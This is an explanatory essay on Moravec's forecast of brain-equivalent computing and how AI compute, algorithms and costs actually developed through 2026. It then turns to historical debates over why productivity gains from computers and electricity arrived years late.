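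His evidence came from computer vision, where thirty years of experiments had shown roughly how much computing power each task needs. He measured it in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

| Computing power | What a vision program can do with it |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot on a mottled background |
| 10 MIPS | Follow a complicated grey patch, as cruise missiles did |
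| 100 MIPS | Follow a road |
| 1,000 MIPS | Form a coarse three-dimensional picture of its surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

Programs had already done the last of these tasks on computers running at about 10 MIPS, but they took about an hour. A machine a thousand times faster would take about four seconds, which is quick enough for a robot picking a part out of a bin.

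### From the retina to the brain

To estimate how much computing a human brain does, Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 points × 10 times a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

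Moravec reckoned that the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

Several people replied in the same journal. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, complained that Moravec had not tried to answer the obvious objections. Anders Sandberg raised one of them, that the retina is a thin, highly specialised tissue and may not be representative of the rest of the brain. He counted signals between groups of cells in the brain's outer layer and arrived at 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

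On the other hand, Moravec's estimate may be too high because he understates the size of the retina. He gives it an area of less than one square centimetre, but an adult's is about eleven. If it is half a millimetre thick, as he says, the brain has only about 2,700 times the retina's volume, and the estimate falls to under 3 million MIPS.

The highest of these figures is about 3,700 times the lowest. Moravec believed that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling every year, and at that pace the difference shifts a forecast by only about twelve years.

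He also offered Deep Blue as a check on his estimate. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue at full speed did the work of an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS. That is a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about that fraction of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so the comparison is weak support for his estimate.

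Moravec predicted that cheap machines would reach his target in the 2020s. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of it, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and nobody would spend that on imitating one person. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Personal computers offered somewhat more than 100 MIPS in 1997, so they needed to become nearly a million times faster, which would take 20 doublings. That meant 20 years if computing power doubled every year, or 30 years if it doubled every 18 months, as it had in the 1980s.

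### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Many AI researchers thought such predictions absurd, because fifty years of work had barely produced the abilities of an insect. Moravec replied that the field had stood still for thirty of those years. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS.

According to Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, the computers in AI laboratories stayed at about 1 MIPS because the laboratories had less money for each machine. They had $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, paid for by the American defence budget, then $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. The price of 1 MIPS fell a thousandfold over this period, and the field used the savings to give more people a computer. Chess was an exception, because computer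 companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. Oil exploration was probably another.

Hanson asked whose computer Moravec had in mind. If progress depends on the typical researcher's machine, a government could speed it up by firing most of the researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the best machine available to anyone in the field, Moravec needed to show that the power of the best machine had also stopped growing, but some AI laboratories had owned large parallel computers before 1990.

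In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on one of those parallel computers, a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, because the processors spent so long passing data to each other. His desktop workstation delivered 20 MIPS. As for firing people, he agreed that concentrating the equipment in 1 per cent of the laboratories would give each of them a hundredfold increase in computing power, worth about seven years of progress. But he thought ten researchers with enormous computers would be too few to make all the necessary discoveries, because much of the work was trial and error and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson answered that the argument needed a formula for how discoveries depend on both people and machines.

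He also objected that Moravec's best examples came from fields such as vision and speech, where everyone knew that programs needed fast computers. Many researchers had avoided those fields and worked on problems where they thought the obstacle was how few facts a program contained. Faster chips would not supply those facts. Researchers later found that a program could learn them from text, but learning on that scale needed far more computing power than anyone in AI had in 1998.

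### From reading print to ChatGPT

AI researchers' computers finally began to improve after 1990, reaching about 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Programs that could read most printed text had appeared in the late 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS, but they relied on hand-written rules for recognising parts of letters. On computers faster than 100 MIPS, programs could learn an unusual typeface from examples. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Sphinx II, which transcribed continuous speech from any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words. It had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by volunteers.

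Moravec made two predictions based on these programs, and both have held up well. He expected learning to replace hand-written rules as computers grew faster. He also expected companies to train programs on large computers and copy the results to cheap ones, so that customers would not have to repeat the training. AI companies now work in much this way, though most customers use the trained model over the internet.

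The method that eventually succeeded was the neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the computer runs an example through the network, measures the error and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this millions of times or more. Almost all the work is multiplication and addition that a machine can do in parallel, which graphics chips do best.

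In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained a network called AlexNet on two graphics cards made for video games. It took five or six days to learn from 1.2 million labelled photographs. In that year's ImageNet competition, programs had five guesses at what each photograph showed. The Toronto entry missed 15.3 per cent of the time, and its nearest rival 26.2 per cent. AlexNet's design was similar to networks that Yann LeCun had used to read handwritten digits in 1989, but it was much larger. Earlier uses of computers had supplied the missing processing power and data. Gamers had paid for the development of the chips, and internet users had posted the photographs.

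Training AlexNet in 2012 took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, a total known as the model's *training compute*. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found in 2022 that the training compute of notable AI systems had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, more than 600,000 times as many as AlexNet. At the rates Coyle and Hampton measured, computing on GPUs became only about seven times cheaper in those eight years. Chips designed for AI improved faster, but most of the increase in training compute came from buying more chips and running them for longer.

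GPT-3 is a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. The newsletter Understanding AI tracks such models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 per cent. GPT-2 scored 32.4 per cent and GPT-3 scored 43.9. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent, close to the practical limit, which is about 93 because the exam's answer key contains errors.

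Most people first met these models through ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022. Developers had already been able to pay for access to GPT-3 for two years. ChatGPT ran on an improved version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and anyone could use it for free by typing into a web page.

The next change came from using more computing power to produce each answer. From 2024, companies trained "reasoning" models to work through intermediate steps before replying, which helped most with mathematics, science and programming. They also built agents, systems in which a model can run programs, look at the results and continue without waiting for instructions. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues found that agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes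 a year earlier. By the end of 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for the testing organisation METR that such abilities were becoming harder to measure.

### Did $1,000 buy a brain's worth of computing?

Moravec's 100 million MIPS is 100 trillion instructions a second. In January 2025 the chip company Nvidia launched a graphics card, the RTX 5090, that can do about 105 trillion arithmetic operations a second. Its list price was $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money. Moravec's forecast, made 27 years earlier, was close, although many buyers paid more than the list price, which also doesn't include the computer the card needs.

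A desktop processor with 16 cores, each running three instructions per tick at five billion clock ticks a second, reaches about 240,000 MIPS, roughly 1/400 of Moravec's target. He extrapolated from general-purpose processors like this one and did not foresee that their progress would slow so much. For AI, the graphics card is the fairer comparison, since neural networks consist mostly of the arithmetic it does well.

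But the card could not have produced the AI of 2026 by itself. Training a large model that year took about 10²⁶ operations, which would take one such card about 30,000 years at full speed. To finish in 100 days, a company would need more than 100,000 times the card's computing power. Moravec had suggested that the training computers might be 1,000 times as powerful as the ones in the robots.

His figure for the brain also suggests a different date for when computing power became sufficient. A brain that does 100 trillion operations a second does about 10²³ in its first thirty years. Training GPT-3 took about three times as many, so developers passed the brain's thirty-year total around 2020, shortly before language models became useful to the public. The match may be partly luck, because estimates for the brain vary widely. But the amount of computing used in training still fits the history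 better than the price of a home computer does, because people could share the cost of one very large training run.

### Which skills came first?

Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape and computing power as water slowly rising over it. The water began to cover the lowlands of arithmetic and rote memory in the 1950s, and by 1998 it had reached the foothills of theorem proving and chess. He expected it to cover the peaks of locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction within another fifty years. People find arithmetic hard and walking easy because evolution refined walking over hundreds of millions of years, so what people find hard is a bad guide to what will be hard for a machine.

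Moravec was right that mathematics would come before physical skill. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved Herbert Robbins's conjecture in algebra, which mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. In 2025 leading AI systems reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for school students, according to Bengio and colleagues. "Theorem proving" therefore covers tasks of very different difficulty. EQP worked only with equations and used about 150 trillion instructions, which the brain would get through in a second and a half at the speed Moravec estimated for it. Systems that could solve olympiad problems across several branches of mathematics took almost three more decades.

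The map is wrong about conversation. Social interaction is more than talk, but a machine that can discuss almost any subject, follow a joke and write a tactful letter has much of the skill it requires, and machines could do this while robots were still struggling with housework. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) had expected the opposite order. He thought robots would first learn to see and move, starting with vacuum cleaners that could map a house, and that abstract reasoning would come last, built on a robot's working knowledge of the world. He also thought that broad verbal common sense would "continue to elude" reasoning programs.

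He was referring to hand-built reasoning programs such as Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down common-sense facts one by one, and he was right about those. The common sense came instead from neural networks trained on text. The supply of training data mattered as much as the difficulty of the task. By the 2010s people had put an enormous amount of writing online, and a company could collect it cheaply. There was no comparable record of how it feels to grip a wet glass or pull a sock out of a drawer, and a robot gathers such experience slowly and breaks things in the process. Training data is a complement to computing power, as software and networks are.

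Vision, which Moravec thought would need fairly little computing, was still a weak point in early 2026. Bengio and colleagues found that models that could answer expert science questions had trouble counting objects in a picture and reasoning about physical space.

### Computing power or better methods?

In Moravec's argument, hardware sets the pace of AI. Since 2012, researchers have also found ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites work that found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet with 44 times less training compute than AlexNet had used. The share of total progress that came from such improvements is among the most disputed numbers in the field. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a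 year.

Part of the difficulty is that AI has no natural unit of ability, and tests wear out as models reach full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. They assumed that

score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A model scores 50 per cent on a test whose difficulty equals its ability. GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65, so on a test of difficulty 1.60 with a slope of 1, GPT-4 scores 50 per cent and GPT-5 about 74. With models from different years on one scale, it becomes possible to ask how much less computing a later model needed for the same ability. Their answer was about six times less each year.

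Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced such gains. They took a small modern language model, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed to do equally well. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements they tested made a small model about eight times as efficient as the best design from before 2017. Even with generous allowances for what they could not test, the total gain was under 100-fold, whereas an earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

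Their explanation is that the most important inventions help more at larger scales. The transformer, the design behind nearly all language models since 2017, compares all the words in a passage at once instead of reading them in order. It was 8 times as efficient as the older design in their smallest comparison and 29 times as efficient in a larger one. They project that at the scale of 2023 training runs, its advantage would be 352-fold and the total gain would be 3,360-fold. This is a long projection, since their largest transformer had 29 million weights and GPT-3 had 175 billion. An earlier version of the study, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites, put the total at 6,930-fold.

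Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to the amount of computing used to train them. Better methods mattered far more for small models. Among the major developers, the minimum computing needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold in about two years.

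These results are easier to compare as shares. If methods make training *m* times as efficient while training compute grows *k*-fold, the methods' share of the combined gain is ln(m) ÷ (ln(m) + ln(k)). The first three rows of the table use 4.1-fold annual growth in training compute, the figure Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models.

| Estimate | Gain from better methods | Growth in training compute | Methods' share |
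|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold a year | 4.1-fold a year | 56% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all methods | 2.1-fold a year | 4.1-fold a year | 34% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, only methods that help equally at any scale | 2.6-fold in 11 years | 4.1-fold a year | 6% |
| Mertens and colleagues, methods shared across the industry | 7.5-fold in about two years | About 5,000-fold | 19% |

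The last row depends on a guess about GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. Meta's Llama 2, the model it replaced at the top of the sample, took about 8 × 10²³ operations to train. A 5,000-fold increase would put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷, which looks too high. A lower figure would raise the share credited to methods.

In December 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published evidence that better methods have recently mattered more than computing power. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in abilities in recent years, though computing power was still "perhaps the most important resource". His colleague Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, according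 to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵. Many of the 2026 models therefore used less than five times GPT-4's training compute, yet could do far more. A commenter on backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, noted that McCandlish's statement is consistent with the company's strongest models having used more.

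Kaplan's account may be consistent with the others. Gundlach and colleagues' data end in 2023 and Mertens and colleagues' in March 2025, so both mostly miss the reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning improved models as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. Anthropic also has figures for its own models that outsiders can only guess at. The evidence suggests that computing power contributed more than methods from 2012 to 2023, and that methods have contributed more since then.

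It may be impossible to separate the contribution of computing from that of better methods, because many of the methods are useless without the computing. Gundlach and colleagues would expect progress in methods to slow as well if companies stopped increasing the size of training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because the industry was moving toward them, and with a fixed amount of computing they would have looked for different methods.

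Finding better methods takes computing power too, since researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of the kind Hanson asked for in 1998, in which progress in methods is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

The exponents are rough guesses about today's laboratories, but they can be used to answer Hanson's question. Suppose a laboratory has $100 million worth of computers and 1,000 researchers who cost $100 million a year. If it fired all but ten researchers and spent the savings on hardware, its labour would fall to a hundredth and its computing power would roughly double. Progress would then slow to about 11 per cent of its former pace, which supports Moravec's preference for more researchers.

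### How quickly does an ability become cheap?

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of achieving a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year, which reflects cheaper chips as well as better methods. Roodman and Bye (2026) give an example from an exam of PhD-level science questions in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model scored the same for four hundredths of a cent.

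With the waiting-time formula, a use that is a thousand times too expensive becomes affordable after

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(13) = 6.91 ÷ 2.56 = 2.7 years

The same shortfall took 11 years to close at the faster of Nordhaus's rates. Cheaper chips explain little of the difference. If GPU prices kept falling at their 2015–2022 rate, they would account for about 7 per cent of the 13-fold decline on a logarithmic scale. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. It attributes roughly a threefold annual fall to better algorithms and the rest to hardware and competition.

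The figure of 2.7 years is based on a steady rate of decline, but prices fall fastest when an ability is new. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. For an ability on the market for two years, a thousandfold shortfall would take about four and a half years to close, even if the decline slowed no further.

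A test also measures only part of a job. If an accountant has to check every tax return that a model prepares, the checking is one of the complements in the formula. It does not get 13 times cheaper each year, so the accountant's time might soon be nearly the whole cost.

These rates describe abilities that some model already has. A robot that can tidy any kitchen does not exist yet, so there is no price to extrapolate from, and the formula cannot predict when one will arrive. The initial cost of using the newest abilities is also rising. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of running the best models rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because they are larger and spend longer on each answer.

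## Why did productivity gains come years after the computers?

American firms had been buying computers for more than thirty years when the economist Robert Solow wrote, in a New York Times book review in July 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists still call this mismatch the Solow paradox.

Labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, grew quickly for a quarter of a century after the Second World War. It slowed around 1973 and did not speed up again until the mid-1990s, and the improvement then lasted only about ten years. The economist Chad Syverson gave these figures for the United States in 2017:

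| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% | 26 |
| 1974–1994 | 1.5% | 47 |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% | 25 |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3% | 54 |

Economists also measure total factor productivity, the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain. They find it by subtraction. If output grows by 3 per cent, and extra hours and equipment account for 2 points of that, total factor productivity has grown by 1 per cent. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, the economic historian Paul David (2000) estimates that it grew by about 1.4 per cent a year from 1890 to 1966 and by 0.04 per cent a year from 1966 to 1989.

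Computers probably did not cause this slowdown. Dale Jorgenson of Harvard estimated how much productivity growth came from making computers and other information technology and how much came from everything else. Reed College's *Case of the Day* reproduces his estimates. Between 1948–73 and 1973–90, the contribution from making the technology rose from 0.06 to 0.19 percentage points a year, while the contribution from everything else fell from 0.86 to 0.06. Economists have blamed that fall on oil prices, regulation and the end of an unusual post-war boom, but they have not agreed on an explanation. The narrower puzzle is why computers did so little to make up for the decline, even though firms were spending billions of dollars on machines that improved every year.

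### Were there enough computers to matter?

One answer is that computers were still too small a part of the economy. In growth accounting, the standard method for such questions,

contribution to growth = share of income the input earns × growth rate of the input

Oliner and Sichel (1994) estimated in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* that the stock of computers grew by about 28 per cent a year between 1970 and 1992 but added only 0.16 percentage points a year to output growth. These figures imply that computers earned roughly 0.6 per cent of income. In 1993 they made up 2 per cent of the value of all business equipment and buildings.

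Other writers had quoted much larger shares. Measured in 1987 prices, computers made up 17.8 per cent of business investment in 1993, but computers cost far more in 1987 than in 1993. At the prices firms paid in 1993, the share was 7.6 per cent.

Even when Oliner and Sichel assumed much higher returns on computers, their contribution to growth was still small. Adding software and the staff who ran the computers roughly doubled that contribution, to perhaps a third of a percentage point a year.

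David accepts the calculation but thinks a shortage of computers cannot explain the larger mystery of why total factor productivity growth collapsed. The calculation was also a poor basis for forecasting. In 1994 Oliner and Sichel thought more hardware and software would probably not raise growth much, but a surge began the following year. Firms had started buying computers much faster. Oliner and Sichel reported in a second study, in 2000, that business investment in computers, adjusted for quality, had more than quadrupled since 1995. They still attributed the earlier puzzle to unrealistic expectations.

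### Did the statistics miss the gains?

Three groups of service industries (trade, finance and property, and other services such as health care and law) used more than three quarters of the country's computer capital, and their output is hard to measure. According to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, official statisticians assumed that a bank's output grew in line with its number of employees, so measured output per worker could never change, however many cash machines the bank installed.

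Factories are easier to measure, and there the gains were visible. In the manufacturing industries that used computers most, labour productivity growth rose from 2.8 per cent a year in 1960–73 to 5.7 per cent in 1990–96. In the rest of manufacturing it fell from 3.1 to 2.6 per cent. Outside manufacturing, heavy users managed 0.9 per cent in 1990–96 and other industries 0.8 per cent. If computers helped banks and shops as much as they helped factories, the official figures missed a great deal. (The factory figures may flatter computer users, because computer makers are heavy users of their own products.)

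This explanation has a timing problem, because statisticians measured services badly in the 1950s too, and an error that stays the same size cannot produce a slowdown. If the hard-to-measure industries made up 60 per cent of the economy, statisticians would have had to start missing an extra two percentage points of growth a year in those industries after 1973 to explain the whole fall from 2.7 to 1.5 per cent.

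Those industries grew from about half of private output in 1947–69 to about 60 per cent in 1969–90. But David calculates that this shift explains only about 12 per cent of the slowdown, even on extreme assumptions about how much growth the statistics missed.

He takes another error more seriously, one that computers may have made worse. Statisticians usually add a new product to a price index only once it sells widely, after the steepest fall in its price. Computers made it cheaper to design, stock and track many varieties of a product. Running-shoe styles on sale in the United States went from 5 in the early 1970s to 285 in the late 1990s, and on one rough estimate new products grew from 9 to 46 per cent of a supermarket's stock between 1975 and 1992. This error would at least have grown over time, as the explanation requires. Its size is unknown, though, since many new varieties are probably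 not much better than those already on sale.

### How factories reorganised around electric motors

David is best known for his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer", which argued that nobody should have expected quick results from computers. He compared them with electricity, another general-purpose technology.

In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Machines had to stand where the shafts ran. When factory owners first bought electric motors, they mostly kept this arrangement and used each motor to turn a section of shaft, a system called group drive. It saved some energy but left the factory much as it was.

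The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, and arrange the machines in the order the work required. They could also alter one department without stopping the rest. These changes made most sense in a new building, and an owner whose old factory still worked had little reason to tear it down.

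| Year | Electric motors' share of mechanical power in US factories |
|---|---|
| About 1890 | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. David and Wright (2003) found in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a shared cause.

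In 1979, computers provided 0.56 per cent of the services that American firms got from their equipment, and by 1990 they provided 13.8 per cent. By this measure, when Solow was writing, computers had spread about as far as electric motors had in factories at the start of the twentieth century.

Offices also went through something like group drive, as many firms put personal computers on desks without changing how work passed from one person to another. They used the computers partly to imitate the mainframe's old display terminals. By 2000, David reports, firms widely recognised that owning a personal computer could cost ten times its purchase price, including support and the time staff spent learning new software.

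The main objection, from the economist Jack Triplett, is that computers got cheaper far faster than electricity did, so firms had a stronger reason to change quickly. David replies that the pace of change depends on how hard it is to alter everything around the new machine, which a lower price does not make much easier. His own price data also weaken the comparison. The real price of electric power fell by only 1.3 per cent a year between 1892 and 1902, then by 6.8 per cent a year over the next decade and 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920. So factory owners spent part of those forty years waiting for power to get cheaper, as the threshold model would predict, and only part of them learning how to use it.

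Higher wages also contributed to the 1920s surge in productivity. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and the hourly wage of industrial workers after 1920 was 50 to 70 per cent higher, after inflation, than a decade before. Employers therefore had to make better use of their workers. David and Wright think the surge needed both electricity and more expensive labour. The history of electricity shows that a delay of decades is possible, but it isn't a guide to how long the next delay will last, and David himself warns against using it as one.

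### The productivity J-curve

While a firm reorganises, it pays people for work that produces nothing to sell. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that this distorts the statistics in a predictable way.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. In years 2 and 3, it takes ten of them off production to redesign its procedures around a new computer system and train their colleagues. In year 4, these ten return to production, and the new procedures add four units a year.

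| Year | Workers producing | Workers reorganising | Goods produced | Measured change in productivity | Goods plus new procedures, valued at cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | −10% | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0% | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 104 | +16% | 104 |

Statisticians count all 100 workers throughout, because the firm is still paying them, but count only the goods as output. Measured productivity therefore falls by 10 per cent and later rises by 16 per cent. If they also counted the new procedures as output, productivity would stay level and then rise by 4 per cent. That 4 per cent is a return on the twenty units' worth of work the firm invested in years 2 and 3, so a full set of accounts would show no change in total factor productivity.

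Measured productivity dips and then climbs above where it started, tracing roughly a J on a graph. The measurement error in productivity growth disappears once firms reorganise at a steady pace, even if they never stop.

Nobody keeps a record of these investments, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer them from share prices. If investors value firms with an extra $1 million of computers at $5 million more, the method treats the other $4 million largely as the value of procedures, training and similar assets that came with the computers. In a later draft, they estimate that total factor productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. Software accounts for more of this gap than hardware does.

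Those corrections change the level of productivity a lot, but they change its growth less. A gap that widens from 11.3 to 15.9 per cent over thirteen years adds about 0.3 points a year to growth, which is small beside the 1.5-point fall in labour productivity growth after 2004. Share prices are also an awkward measure, because a firm can be worth more than its equipment when it has a near-monopoly or when investors are overexcited, as they were about internet companies in 1999.

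A more general worry is that the J-curve fits almost any history, because a fall in productivity can be explained as firms investing and a rise as the return on that investment. The idea needs separate evidence that reorganisation is slow and expensive, and the best evidence comes from a survey of computer rooms.

### What slowed the move away from mainframes?

In the late 1980s large organisations still depended on mainframes, and their managers often had to ask a specialist for simple figures. Client/server computing was meant to fix this. A personal computer on the manager's desk, the client, would handle the screen and simple analysis, and request data over a network from a shared machine, the server. The trade press expected organisations to switch quickly.

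Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, followed 12,545 sites that had mainframes in 1989. The sample covered close to 60 per cent of the large computing sites in the United States and included at least one site from nearly 90 per cent of the Fortune 500 companies. A market research firm had interviewed each site's manager every year about the site's machines and its most important programs, usually about thirty of them.

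By 1994, between 42 and 60 per cent of the sites had added servers, depending on how strictly one defines a server, but only 15 per cent had removed their last mainframe. Bresnahan and Greenstein used the kinds of software each site had in 1989 to test several explanations for the delay. Each explanation predicts that sites would switch in a different order.

| Explanation | Sites that should have been slowest | What happened |
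|---|---|---|
| Benefits decide who switches | Simple sites, with the least to gain | They went first |
| Size decides | The largest sites | Size made little difference |
| Supplier lock-in | Sites that relied on the mainframe maker's own software | They started late, with little sign of a late finish |
| Obstruction by computing departments | Sites whose own staff had written much of the software | The complex ones started late, but finished no later |
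| Co-invention costs | Complex sites, with the most to reorganise | They started last and tended to finish late |

The delay in removing the last mainframes seems to have had more to do with the small market for rewritten software than with supplier lock-in, the explanation IBM's critics favoured. Customers with close ties to a mainframe maker were more cautious about starting the move to servers, but the ties did not hold them back for long, and IBM rewrote its main programs to run on servers. The software that delayed the removal of the last mainframe came mostly from independent firms that wrote for a single kind of mainframe. Many of these firms were small, and rewriting a program for a few customers was often unprofitable.

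Managers tended to blame their own computing departments for delays, because the staff had spent their careers learning the old machines. Raising the share of software written in-house by 25 percentage points lengthened the wait for a first server by 10 to 15 per cent at complex sites and by less than 3 per cent at simple ones. But it did not delay the removal of the last mainframe at either kind of site, which is the step that staff protecting their jobs would have resisted most. Bresnahan and Greenstein prefer the explanation that unusual programs take time to rewrite, though they say the evidence favours it only weakly.

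The clearest pattern was that sites adopted servers sooner when they had less co-invention to do, meaning the work of devising applications and reorganising around a new technology. Sites that mainly did scientific calculations had little to reorganise. A site where a quarter of the software was scientific got its first server about 13 per cent sooner than one where that quarter was basic system software, and the gap between scientific sites and the most complex business sites was more than 25 per cent. Oil companies, chemical firms and electronics makers adopted servers early, while banks, insurers and local governments were last. The computer systems of these late adopters determined who could approve a loan, what a clerk saw on the screen and how a manager checked the clerk's work, so a new system meant changing all of those jobs.

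This reverses the usual pattern, in which the people with the most to gain go first and others copy them. Some of the early experience was of little use to later adopters. A bank, for example, could learn little from an oil company's seismic models.

Switching systems was also expensive. For safety, some sites ran the old and new systems side by side for months, paying twice for the same output, as in the second year of the J-curve example. Bresnahan later offered rough figures for the total cost. For each dollar that computer and software companies spend on invention, he thought, their customers spend three to ten dollars on technical work such as programming. He put the cost of devising new business procedures at three to ten times that of all the technical work, including the sellers' invention. Taken literally, each dollar of the sellers' invention requires between $12 and $110 of new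 procedures. The range is too wide to be much use in a calculation, but even $12 is a lot of unmeasured investment.

When the study ended, 85 per cent of its sites had yet to remove their last mainframe, as far as the survey could tell, so it is more reliable about which sites started late than about which finished late. Early servers were also less dependable than mainframes, so a bank may have been waiting for better machines as well as better procedures. The study gives direct evidence of what slowed the switch, but it did not measure productivity, so it is only an indirect guide to what the delay cost the economy.

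### Did the surge come from making computers or from using them?

By 2000 most economists agreed that computers had contributed to the productivity surge. They disagreed about whether the gains extended much beyond the factories that made computers and chips, which employed a small share of the workforce.

Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh estimated in 2000 that labour productivity growth had risen by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s. They attributed roughly half of the increase to extra equipment per worker, much of it computers, and the rest to faster growth in total factor productivity. Oliner and Sichel attributed about two thirds of a similar increase to computers and related technology, more to their use than to their production.

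By Jorgenson's figures, the production of information technology accounted for 0.50 of the 0.75 percentage points of yearly growth in total factor productivity in 1995–99, or two thirds. But it had already contributed 0.25 points in 1990–95, so it supplied only about half of the acceleration. The other half came from the rest of the economy, whose contribution rose from slightly below zero to 0.25 points.

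Robert Gordon of Northwestern University doubted that the rest of the economy had improved at all. In a boom like that of the late 1990s, firms get more out of the staff and machines they already have. After allowing for this, he found in 2000 that total factor productivity growth had slowed in the 88 per cent of the private economy outside durable goods manufacturing, which includes computer making. He argued that computer makers had become much more efficient, while their customers had simply bought more computers.

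Firms cut their spending on computers in the recession of 2001, yet productivity kept growing quickly until about 2004. Gordon's adjustment for the business cycle had evidently removed too much of the earlier growth. Stiroh also found that productivity growth sped up more during the surge in industries that had invested most heavily in computers beforehand than in other industries. This is consistent with delayed gains from reorganisation but doesn't prove them.

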